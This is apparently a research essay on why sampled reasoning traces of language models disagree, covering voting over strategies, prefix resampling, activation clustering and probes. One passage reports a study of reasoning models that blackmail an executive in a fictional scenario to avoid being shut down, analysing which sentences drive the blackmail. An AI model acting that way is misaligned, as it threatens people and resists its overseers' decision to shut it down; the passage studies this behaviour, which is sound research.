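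A preference for one strategy isn't always harmful. Wu and colleagues prove that a model has a lower expected error rate when it favours simpler strategies, assuming that strategies needing more tokens fail more often. But the theorem concerns the average error of single traces, and the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the wrong traces agree.

The TTS-Uniform method lists strategies for a problem, divides the samples equally among them, discards the strategies whose answers have the highest entropy, and takes a majority vote over the remaining answers. The divergence for GPT-4o-mini on the 2024 problems fell from 0.138 to between 0.020 and 0.040, so the instructions did change what the model wrote.

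With 32 samples per problem, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.3% under self-consistency to 23.3% under the best version of TTS-Uniform, or from one problem to seven out of 30. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 56.6% to 70.0%. On AQuA, an easier set of algebra questions, GPT-4o-mini gained less than one point. Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain on the AIME came from the prescribed strategies, since its accuracy was already 20.0% without the entropy filter. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of varied strategies from that of having any plan at all. A control that gave all 32 samples the same plan would help separate them.

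### Resampling where traces part

Prefix resampling leaves the prompt unchanged. If two traces share an opening and then diverge at some step, we can sample many continuations from just before and just after that step. Comparing continuations of one prefix is like running a small randomised experiment, because the earlier text is the same for all of them and the model draws each next sentence at random given the text so far.

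Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to every sentence of 20 traces by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. The traces came from ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one wrong trace for each. For a given sentence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 100 continuations that keep the sentence, and record their final answers.
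2. Sample 100 continuations from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place.
3. Of these, keep only the ones whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, judged by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

If P is the distribution with a different sentence and Q the distribution with the original, the importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

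D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose that in the cube-tower problem, 98% of continuations after the claim "any of three colours can be left over" reach 3780 and the other 2% reach 1260. With a different sentence in its place, 30% reach 3780 and 70% reach 1260. The divergence is then 0.7 log₂ (0.7/0.02) + 0.3 log₂ (0.3/0.98), or about 3.1 bits. It would be 0 if replacing the sentence left the percentages unchanged.

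Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had more influence on average than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older test, which interrupts the trace and makes the model answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. The rankings differ because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but predictable once the model has chosen its plan.

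On these problems, the final answer seems to depend more on the choice of direction than on a typical calculation. Slips could still be common or harmful, though. About a third of all the sentences were calculations, and if only a few of them contain a slip, those few can decide the answer while hardly affecting the category's average. The study's main analysis also covers only one model and ten problems.

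The embedding filter in step 3 can remove the comparisons we most need. "Each line-up gives one tower" and "each line-up gives three towers" differ by only a word or two, so the filter may treat them as equivalent even though they lead to different answers. A judge that compares the claims would be safer.

One of the ten problems is to find the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. In a correct trace, the model first used the digit-by-digit method but overlooked the leading zero, which gave 20. While it followed this idea in sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that ended in the correct answer, 19, steadily declined. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. The model eventually got 19, rechecked its arithmetic because this conflicted with 20, and explained that leading zeros don't count. Forcing the model to answer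 immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the conversion has only just begun.

A sharp change shows where a trace was decided, but it doesn't distinguish a slip from a rival argument. Once a casework trace contains "280 + 420 = 700", most continuations will answer 700, just as most will answer 3780 after the claim about the leftover colour. Resampling from just before the deciding step helps tell the two apart. In the casework trace, the continuations that reach a different answer add the missing 560 and keep the strategy, while in the trace that answers 3780, they switch to a different argument, that each line-up gives only one tower. If 90% of the casework continuations omit the last case again, the error is no longer a random slip, even though the strategy would give the right answer if carried out in full.

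### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may seem to have no effect because the model makes the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they have to resample before an idea stays out of the trace. Their test case is a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI system that has learned of an executive's affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

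Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and their complete absence barely changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. When Macar and colleagues replaced each sentence only once, all sentence types looked about equally important. The stricter measure selects continuations partly by what happens later in them, so some of the difference may reflect other features of those continuations. For the cube towers, replacing "count the cases separately" once isn't enough if the model returns to casework three sentences later.

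Macar and colleagues also compared ways to insert an idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern, into a reasoning trace. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences that the model generated at the insertion point, selected because they expressed the idea, had much larger effects and for some ideas eliminated the behaviour. The methods differed less in their effect on the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted there after 67% of the model's own sentences and 62–65% of the others.

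This is a reason to be careful with prescribed strategies, since someone else's description of a method may not fit how a model would use it. The evidence comes from inserting sentences mid-trace in tasks about blackmail and whistleblowing, so it may not carry over to instructions in a maths prompt. Where ordinary sampling already produces both methods, we can avoid prescribing one by cutting traces just after the model has chosen its method.

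Resampling every sentence takes a lot of computation. An average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each would mean about 14,400 per trace. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 traces for each résumé and version of the applicant's name, and sampled only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions over each cluster. Remarks that the applicant's previous job was more senior, for example, strongly reduced that rate.

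The same design would work for clusters of steps in a mathematics problem. A cluster that appears in 400 traces gives 400 comparisons of the outcome before and after the step, so the standard error of its average effect is at most about √(0.5/400) = 0.035. But the average can hide opposite effects if the same step ends a correct solution in one trace and leads to an error in another.

### Do different methods fail independently?

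If different methods lead to different mistakes, a vote over several methods should be more reliable than a vote over repeated attempts with one method. Lee and colleagues tested this with prescribed plans. For each problem, they had several plans that led to correct solutions, and they sampled solutions for each plan. They then formed equal-sized sets of solutions that covered different numbers of plans. Because they chose the plans at random, the average accuracy of a single solution was the same for all sets.

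Sets of solutions that covered more plans did better under majority voting and when the best-rated solution was picked, and they were more likely to include at least one correct solution. This held for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and GPT-4o-mini.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem 90% of the time with one plan and 30% of the time with another. If it picks one plan at random and samples four solutions from it, the chance that at least one is correct is the average of 1 − 0.1⁴ and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.88. If it samples two solutions from each plan, the chance is 1 − 0.1² × 0.7² = 0.995. Sampling from both plans helps as long as they differ in how often they succeed, because a random choice might land on the worse one. This holds even if both plans produce the same wrong answers.

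Voting needs more favourable conditions. With many samples and only one common wrong answer, the correct answer wins the vote under an even mix of these two plans because 60% of the solutions are correct. If the plans' success rates were 60% and 20%, only 40% of the mixed solutions would be correct, and the wrong answer would win. Drawing every sample from one plan chosen at random would still give the correct answer half the time.

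Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, found no benefit from prompting a model to use varied strategies in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at temperature 1.0, with access to Python, and chose an answer by weighted vote. Nitarach supplemented the original prompt with others that told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

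| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 8 original (21 runs) | 39.3 on average |
| 5 original, 1 of each other | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |

These results can't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity steadily lowers performance. Each mixture ran only once, and the standard deviation between runs of the original system was 1.7 problems, so all three mixtures' scores are within the noise. The even mixture also scored about 37.8, the average of the four prompts used alone. The data are compatible with a small gain, a small loss or no effect. Nitarach's conclusion that the choice of model matters more has better support, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with the same number of attempts.

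The paper also argues that varied prompts can't help because errors at high temperature are already uncorrelated. Its estimate of the correlation between attempts at one problem is

ρ̂ = (v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²) / (p̂(1 − p̂))

where v of the N attempts are correct and p̂ = v/N. Substituting v = Np̂ turns the numerator into −p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), so the estimate is always −1/(N − 1), whatever the attempts do. It is −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, which are exactly the values that the paper reports for those numbers. All 19 estimates are negative because of this algebra, and they contain no information about whether errors coincide.

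### What could reconcile the two results

The two studies compare varied strategies with different baselines. Lee and colleagues' single-plan sets use a randomly chosen plan, while Nitarach's baseline uses the prompt that did best in the long run. In the example with success rates of 90% and 30%, the mixture beats a random choice of plan but not the better plan, which finds a correct solution with probability 0.9999. Mixing protects against choosing a bad method, which matters less when we already know a good one.

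Nitarach's strategies are also more general than Lee and colleagues' plans, which each describe an approach to one problem. A judge had confirmed that those plans were distinct. Advice like "Start with small cases" fits many problems, so two traces with different prompts may use the same central idea, and Nitarach didn't check which strategies the traces used. Nitarach suggests that the original prompt may already have produced several strategies at temperature 1.0, but this can't be taken for granted, because Wu and colleagues found lopsided mixes of strategies in GPT-4o-mini.

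The competition system may also have reduced the variety somewhat, because it stopped as soon as four of the eight attempts agreed on an answer. In the mixture where five attempts used the original prompt, four of those could agree and end the process before any of the other three attempts had finished.

The most important difference between Lee and colleagues' work and Nitarach's may be whether the model can carry out the methods. Lee and colleagues kept a plan only if Qwen3-4B solved the problem with it at least once in eight tries. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to look for several approaches, and accuracy improved mainly on problems the model could solve by each approach. Nitarach applied the same prompts to every problem without such a filter. When used alone, the small-cases prompt gave a score 2.3 problems below the baseline, and the classify prompt gave one 3.3 below.

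Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this difference directly. They collected 4,895 hard problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model, and extracted the strategies from both. They then gave each strategy on its own as guidance to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A strategy's executability is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer with this guidance. They estimate it from T attempts as

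(1 + number of correct attempts) / (2 + T)

so three successes in five attempts give 4/7, or 0.57. The added constants keep a few lucky or unlucky attempts from producing an estimate of 1 or 0.

Strategies that were common in correct solutions often didn't make good guidance. Case analysis and coordinate methods tended to work better when taken from a model's solution, while similar triangles and prime factorisation tended to work better when taken from a person's. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B solved 67.3% of the problems without guidance and 74.0% with strategies that Liang and colleagues' system predicted it could execute, a gain of two problems out of 30, averaged over five runs. Guidance chosen by similarity to the problem raised the score by at most 1.3 points.

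The definition counts a correct answer even if the model ignored the guidance. Liang and colleagues found that correct solutions were much more likely than wrong ones to use at least one of the suggested strategies, which makes it less likely that the gain came just from a longer prompt. But their system puts up to five strategies in one prompt and samples a single solution, so it doesn't test a vote across methods.

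Both results could be right, because adding a method helps if the model can execute it and otherwise adds wrong votes. But neither study measures whether methods fail independently. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that solutions with the same plan tend to succeed or fail together, but they don't show whether different plans lead to the same wrong answer. We could test this by applying Althoubi's collision index separately to pairs of wrong traces that share a strategy and pairs that don't. If the index is as high between strategies as within them, a vote over several methods offers little protection against a shared mistake.

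### How to read the patterns

The table applies to problems with one right answer and requires repeated samples for each method. Preferably, the method is prescribed or the model has chosen it before the cut.

| Answers | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each method is steady, but they give different answers | Rival arguments, at least one of them wrong | The first commitment on which they differ |
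| One method is steady and another varies | The second method is harder for the model to carry out | Whether it gives the steady answer once the slips are corrected |
| All methods vary in the same way | Slips in a shared step, two readings of the question, or groups that are too coarse | Continuations from before the choice of method, and the premises within each group |
| All methods are steady and agree | A correct answer, or a mistake that all the methods share | Readings, premises and values that they have in common |
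| Only one method appears, and it is steady | Nothing yet about whether the method is right | Samples with another method prescribed |

Slips usually show up as variation, so more samples help to expose them. But a method that is consistently wrong looks as reliable as a correct one, because its answers don't vary. For example, the rule of four binary digits per base-16 digit gives 20 for 66666 every time, with no multiplication error. Comparing intermediate results may not help either, since the numbers in the trace that answers 3780 would make it count as a near miss.

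Wu and colleagues' entropy filter can even favour such a method. Suppose we prescribe three methods for the cube towers and sample ten traces with each. The mapping gives 1260 ten times, the casework gives 1260 seven times and 700 three times, and the argument that multiplies by three gives 3780 ten times. 1260 wins a plain vote over 3780 by 17 to 10. But only the casework has any entropy, so a filter that drops the least stable method removes it and leaves a tie between 1260 and 3780.

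Correcting such a method means testing its premise, and a smaller version of the problem is often enough. For example, one red, one blue and one green cube can be lined up in 3! = 6 ways. If towers are two cubes high, one cube is left over, and the argument that it can have any of three colours gives 18 towers. Listing the towers gives only six: red–blue, blue–red, red–green, green–red, blue–green and green–blue.

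## What the groups suggest about how a model represents a problem

Checking a premise on a smaller problem can show that an argument is wrong, but not what happens inside the model as it writes the argument. If traces for the cube towers fall into two groups, the model may represent the problem internally in two stable ways. It may instead word the same reasoning in two ways, or settle on an answer first and then write one of several possible explanations. All three could produce the same groups of text, so researchers have also grouped the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

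### A graph of active neurons

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SliceGraph*, compared the activations of many runs on the same problem. They used three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and 318 mathematics and science problems, which gives 954 combinations of problem and model, or cells. For each cell they sampled 64 runs and built a graph:

1. At every token, record the 2,000 most active neurons (units inside the model that each output one number per token).
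2. Divide the trace into rows of 32 tokens and keep the 500 neurons with the highest total activity in each row. Combine eight rows into a slice of 256 tokens, and keep only the list of neurons, not how active each one was.
3. Compare two slices by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 1,000 neurons have 500 in common, the overlap is 500/1500, or 1/3.
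4. Link two slices if each is among the six closest to the other.
5. Find regions of at least three slices that stay connected whichever single slice one removes.
6. Describe each correct run by the regions it visits, and group runs that visit similar regions into families.

The fifth step keeps one chance resemblance from joining two regions, much like the strict merging rules for graphs built from text. In the last step, regions that few runs visit count for more. If c_b is the share of runs that visit region b, the region has weight w_b = 1/c_b, up to a maximum of 100, and the similarity of two runs is

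J(r, r′) = Σ w_b over regions both runs visit / Σ w_b over regions either run visits

Suppose every run on the cube towers visits a setup region (weight 1), a quarter visit a mapping region (weight 4) and a tenth visit a casework region (weight 10). A mapping run and a casework run then have a similarity of 1/(1 + 4 + 10) = 0.07, while two mapping runs have a similarity of 1. The shared setup adds little to the similarity between different strategies, whereas it distorts distances between whole texts. The Louvain algorithm, another standard tool for finding densely linked groups, then divides the runs into families.

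The correct runs split into several families in 85.5% of the 954 cells, with an average of 4.66 families per cell. On average, 76.6% of pairs of correct runs belonged to different families. Chen and colleagues call such pairs process isomers because they reach the same answer by different routes. The share of cells with several families was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (78.3%) and for Qwen3-32B (89.6%).

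The 85.5% includes cells with too few correct runs to compare. Of the 834 cells with enough, 816 (97.8%) split. When Chen and colleagues limited each cell to 16 correct runs, the rate was 100%. By contrast, the judge used by Ju and colleagues found essentially one strategy in 58% of problems. The problems were different, but a method that finds several families in almost every cell can't identify which problems allow several approaches. A useful control would be to cluster runs that all follow one prescribed plan. If they also split into four or five families, the families must reflect something other than strategy.

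For Qwen2.5-Math-72B the rate was only 67.3%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the larger model solving many problems in nearly the same way every time. That explanation can't account for the result on HMMT25, a set of 30 competition problems, where the model averaged 0.47 correct families per problem and only four problems had more than one. At least 20 of the 30 must have had no correct family, most likely because the model failed to solve them.

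### What people saw in the families

Two people who didn't know how the graph had grouped the runs checked the regions and families separately. For the regions, they judged whether the two slices in each pair performed the same reasoning operation, such as solving a quadratic or writing up the answer. Their judgments matched the graph for 88.9% and 90.3% of 72 pairs, so the regions correspond well to shared steps.

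The families correspond less well to strategies. The table gives one annotator's judgments of 77 pairs of runs from eight cells.

| Pairs of runs | Same strategy | Different strategies | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Different families | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Excluding uncertain pairs, the annotator judged that the two runs used the same strategy in 94.4% of pairs from the same family, but that they used different strategies in only 47.6% of pairs from different families. Chen and colleagues conclude that the families make finer distinctions than people would make when naming strategies. For example, in one pair from different families, one run began with numbers and the other with theory.

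The 94.4% is less impressive than it looks, because the annotator saw the same strategy in 45 of the 57 decided pairs, so calling every pair "same" would match one more judgment than the family labels do. The labels still carry some information about strategy, since different strategies were much rarer within families than across them. By my count from the table, kappa is about 0.46. The eight cells may also be unusual, because Chen and colleagues chose ones with at least four correct families. The annotators read at most 15,000 characters of each run, from its start, middle and end, so they could have missed a decisive step.

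If the families are finer than strategies, the extra distinctions could come from the order of steps, rechecking, wording or length. Chen and colleagues report a between-family variance ratio of 0.46 for length and say that the families don't simply sort runs by length. But if this ratio is between-family variance divided by total variance, as is usual, nearly half the variation in length lies between families.

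### How stable the families are

The number of families depends on a Louvain setting called resolution. Chen and colleagues used 1.0, and higher values produce more and smaller families.

| Resolution | Pairs of correct runs in different families |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.5% |
| 1.0 | 76.6% |
| 1.5 | 86.5% |
| 2.0 | 91.5% |

A harder test is whether the same runs stay together when the graph changes, as they should tend to if a model has four stable ways of representing a problem. Chen and colleagues built graphs from 32 of the 64 runs, placed the other 32 in them and grouped those 32 into families. There were several families in 91.0% of cells, but their membership had changed a great deal. The median normalised mutual information between the new and the original families was 0.24, where 1 means identical groupings. The real agreement is probably even lower, because this measure isn't corrected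 for chance. A graph of 32 runs may be too sparse, but so far there is little sign that the same runs stay together.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the lists of neurons with embeddings of each slice's text, only 21 of the 954 cells gave a usable graph. They attribute this to all slices for one problem being about the same topic, which makes their embeddings too similar to separate. The neuron lists evidently preserve distinctions that this small embedding model misses. The text may still contain those distinctions, since semantic step clustering produced working graphs from text by using much shorter pieces and merging rules designed for them.

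A more important limit for studying disagreement is that the families contain only correct runs. For a given problem these all have the same answer, so the families can't show whether different answers come from different routes. The underlying graph does include wrong runs, and Chen and colleagues used them to score each region by how much more often runs that visit it succeed than other runs do. They then spread the scores to neighbouring regions. In 67.6% of the 479 cells with enough right and wrong runs, the highest-scoring regions formed several disconnected areas. But randomly reassigning which runs were correct raised this figure to 85.4%, so several disconnected areas aren't evidence of several separate routes to success. One could study disagreement by building families from all 64 runs and calculating how much of the entropy of the answers the families account for.

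### Clusters of steps from many problems

Other studies pool activations from many problems, which tends to produce a different kind of group. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) split traces into steps at the line breaks and averaged the hidden states in each step. (A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer of the model passes to the next for a given token.) They ran k-means with 200 clusters on these averages from all the questions in a benchmark. One cluster contained multiplications, another contained additions, and a third contained sentences that start with "Wait".

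Each trace is a path through these clusters. Minegishi and colleagues found that a reasoning model returned to earlier clusters about five times per trace, far more often than the base model did, and that its paths covered a wider range of clusters. They connect both properties with better reasoning. But a return to the addition cluster only means that the trace contains another addition, and a casework solution can involve multiplying, adding and multiplying again without any revision. Long traces also repeat clusters by chance. If 20 steps landed in the 200 clusters at random, the probability of at least one return would be nearly 60%. A 14-billion-parameter model had returns in every trace, and Minegishi and colleagues suspect that switching languages mid-trace contributed, which would mean that clusters of hidden states can also reflect wording.

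*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found clusters that match phases of a trace. On a benchmark of social situations, most traces described the scenario, then evaluated the options, then gave the answer. Like reasoning styles, these phases don't distinguish one argument from another.

Some of the groups may not be natural. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning sentences into 12 k-means clusters and found that some were associated with changes of decision. K-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, but HDBSCAN, which can leave points out, treated 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The k-means clusters can still help find sentences where a decision changes, but they don't show that the model has 12 distinct states.

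*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) provides the best evidence that activations reflect methods across problems. A single mathematical sub-skill dominated 81.8% of its TF-IDF clusters, while two judges found a shared approach in 77–82% of its activation clusters. In one such activation cluster, the traces calculate several named quantities in turn and then combine them. That description fits both the casework for the cube towers and a shopping bill, so an approach in this sense is broader than a strategy for one problem.

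Pooling can also mislead because activations that seem to reflect the quality of a trace may only reflect how hard the question is, as *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out. Comparing runs on the same problem, as Chen and colleagues do, removes this confusion.

### Learning a variable for the strategy

Clustering looks for strategies after the model has written its traces. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, instead trained a model to use an explicit hidden variable z for the strategy. A router r chooses z after reading the problem x, and a generator g writes the trace y using both:

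p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

Here p(y | x) is the original model's probability of writing trace y. Both parts start from the original model, so the generator can already write the right mix of traces without z. It can therefore fit the original model perfectly by ignoring z. In the experiments, standard training did produce variables that had little to do with strategy.

Altabaa and Lafferty therefore give more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, because these tokens often determine which strategy a trace follows. One of their tasks is to add the numbers 3, 7, 2 and 8. Adding from left to right gives the trace 3+7=10, 10+2=12, 12+8=20. Adding in pairs gives 3+7=10, 2+8=10, 10+10=20. If a third strategy starts from the right with 8, and all three are equally likely, the opening 3 in the left-to-right trace has probability 2/3 and a surprisal of −log(2/3)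 = 0.41. The 10 that opens the second step has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 0.69. The arithmetic and the chosen order determine everything else, so these two tokens get almost all the extra weight.

Altabaa and Lafferty test whether the variable z represents a strategy by drawing a value of z for one problem, reusing it for another of the same type and checking whether the model uses the same strategy for both. With three equally common strategies, a variable that had no effect on the generator's output would pass a third of the time. Their method produced variables that carried strategies over to new problems, but standard training did not. Weighting the most predictable tokens instead made the strategies match less often.

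Testing whether z keeps the same meaning across problems is stricter than testing whether it separates strategies within one problem. A variable could separate strategies perfectly within each problem while the same value meant "left to right" for one list of numbers and "in pairs" for the next. Even the successful variables had no fixed meaning across types of task, since the same values could stand for one strategy in sorting and an unrelated one in addition.

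The experiments show that the method can recover a strategy variable when the strategies are known to exist. Altabaa and Lafferty built the strategies in by first training their models on six types of simple task, with three strategies for each. The traces also used a fixed notation that did not allow rewording. In ordinary prose, the choice between "so" and "therefore" is also hard to predict, so a method that rewards z for explaining surprising tokens might learn habits of wording as well as strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty do not settle whether the method would work on open-ended reasoning.

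### When the answer comes before the explanation

A group of traces might also share an explanation that had no part in producing the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how early answers settle by making the model answer with no reasoning, and also by stopping its reasoning after every sentence and making it answer immediately. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

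These averages combine very different tasks. The table gives the results before Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief changes. The last column appears to cover only traces whose answer changed, since the figure for choosing a tool would otherwise be close to 100%.

| Task | Answer never changes, Qwen3-4B | Range over six model settings | Reasoning after the last change, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
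| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87–99% | 41.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 50–68% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 54–88% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 8–31% | 42.6% |

When Qwen3-4B chooses a tool, its reasoning almost never changes the choice, so groups of such traces may well be groups of explanations for a choice already made. In mathematics, the answer changed at least once in about 81% of traces. The title's claim therefore poorly describes the problems used in most clustering studies, at least if "early" means before the reasoning starts.

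The model may still settle on an answer well before the trace ends. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME, 32–67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed. Some of this later text may check the answer rather than explain it, like the second method in many of the traces about binary digits. When Datta and colleagues stopped the reasoning early, saving about 500 tokens per question reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the numeric problems reduced it by about 4%, so some of the later text was useful.

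In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and usually did so much more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. This is better evidence of an early decision than prediction alone, because it shows that changing the activations changes the answer.

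An early decision of this kind can explain why a model's usual answer differs from one question to the next, but not why ten samples for the same question disagree. Before the first sampled token, all ten runs have the same prompt and weights, so their activations match apart from rounding errors. A probe at that point makes the same prediction for every run.

### Telling the interpretations apart

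The three interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens when we change a trace or the activations behind it.

| Test | Stable representation | Habit of wording | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the traces, run them through the model and group the activations again | The groups stay the same | The groups break up | The groups may stay the same |
| Force an answer before the trace commits to a method | The answer is often still open | The answer doesn't depend on the group | The final answer is already there |
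| Replace the sentence that chooses the method and sample new continuations | The later steps change, and sometimes the answer | Only the phrasing changes | The argument changes but the answer doesn't |
| Push the activations towards another group | The model switches method | The model switches phrasing | The model switches explanation but keeps its answer |

The third test is causal and uses prefix resampling. It works best on problems where the methods lead to different answers. For the cube towers, switching from the mapping to casework should leave the answer at 1260 even if the method fully determines it, so we would have to check whether the intermediate results change. Switching from the mapping to the argument that multiplies by three should change the answer to 3780.

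*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes training probes on a model's activations at several points, from 0 to 1,500 tokens into the reasoning, to predict whether the trace will derive its answer or find it by enumeration. The control shuffles the strategy labels within each problem type, so each strategy's frequency there stays the same. A probe that has only learned which types of problem usually call for enumeration should do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

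*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) concludes that probes that seem to detect a kind of reasoning can instead be detecting the format of the task. Its steering experiments compare a push towards another kind of reasoning with pushes in random directions. If k of N random pushes have at least as large an effect, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so with 19 random pushes it can't fall below 0.05. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that much of the reasoning happens in hidden states, but it too treats a successful probe as evidence of when information is present, not whether the model uses it.

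None of the clustering studies described here runs all four tests, so the evidence for each interpretation is incomplete. Wording clearly affects some groups, such as the text clusters of Erata and colleagues, but their main claim about behaviour rests on which variable the model picks, not on how it describes the choice. The idea that the model picks an answer first and then explains it fits tool selection well and multiple-choice questions partly. It fits mathematics less well, because answers there usually change during the reasoning. In the trace about binary digits that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, the choice of method also affected the answer.

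The evidence for stable representations is the weakest. Hidden states contain information about strategy, since Altabaa and Lafferty could predict the strategy from them before training any hidden variable. But the prediction worked best where the trace had already reached strategy-specific steps, so the probes may partly have been detecting the text so far. Chen and colleagues' result is ambiguous in the same way, because a neuron that is active while the model writes about line-ups may respond to the word or to the idea. Running reworded traces through the model and comparing the families would help to settle this, and would take much less compute than sampling new traces.

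### Why several groups need not mean several beliefs

A model can produce two clusters of solutions without holding two beliefs about the problem. The mapping and the casework are compatible, and someone who understands the cube towers can accept both. The families in SliceGraph are even weaker evidence of different beliefs, because all the runs in them agree on the answer.

All runs of one prompt start from the same internal state, so that state must allow for every strategy that later appears. A single set of probabilities is enough for a model to start 70% of its traces with the mapping and 30% with casework. The groups form during sampling. Halfway through, the hidden state of a casework trace differs from that of a mapping trace partly because the preceding text differs.

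The same traces can also support several groupings. Suppose a model uses either mapping or casework and opens each trace with either "Let's" or "We", with all four combinations equally likely. We can describe its output as a mixture of two methods or of two opening words, and both descriptions give every trace the same probability. Altabaa and Lafferty make the general point that many different hidden variables can reproduce the same output, so fitting the output can't show which of them, if any, the model uses.

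Incompatible commitments, such as "each line-up gives one tower" and "each line-up gives three towers", are better evidence of rival beliefs, but a model that writes the first in 70% of traces and the second in 30% may just be uncertain. To test whether the second claim, which is false, affects anything beyond the next calculation, we could stop a trace right after it and ask about the smaller version with three cubes. An answer of 18 would show that the claim carries over to a new problem, while an answer of 6 would suggest that it doesn't. The model might also answer 18 only because it follows whatever its context contains, so we could put the same claim in the prompt as another person's suggestion and compare how often the model answers 18.
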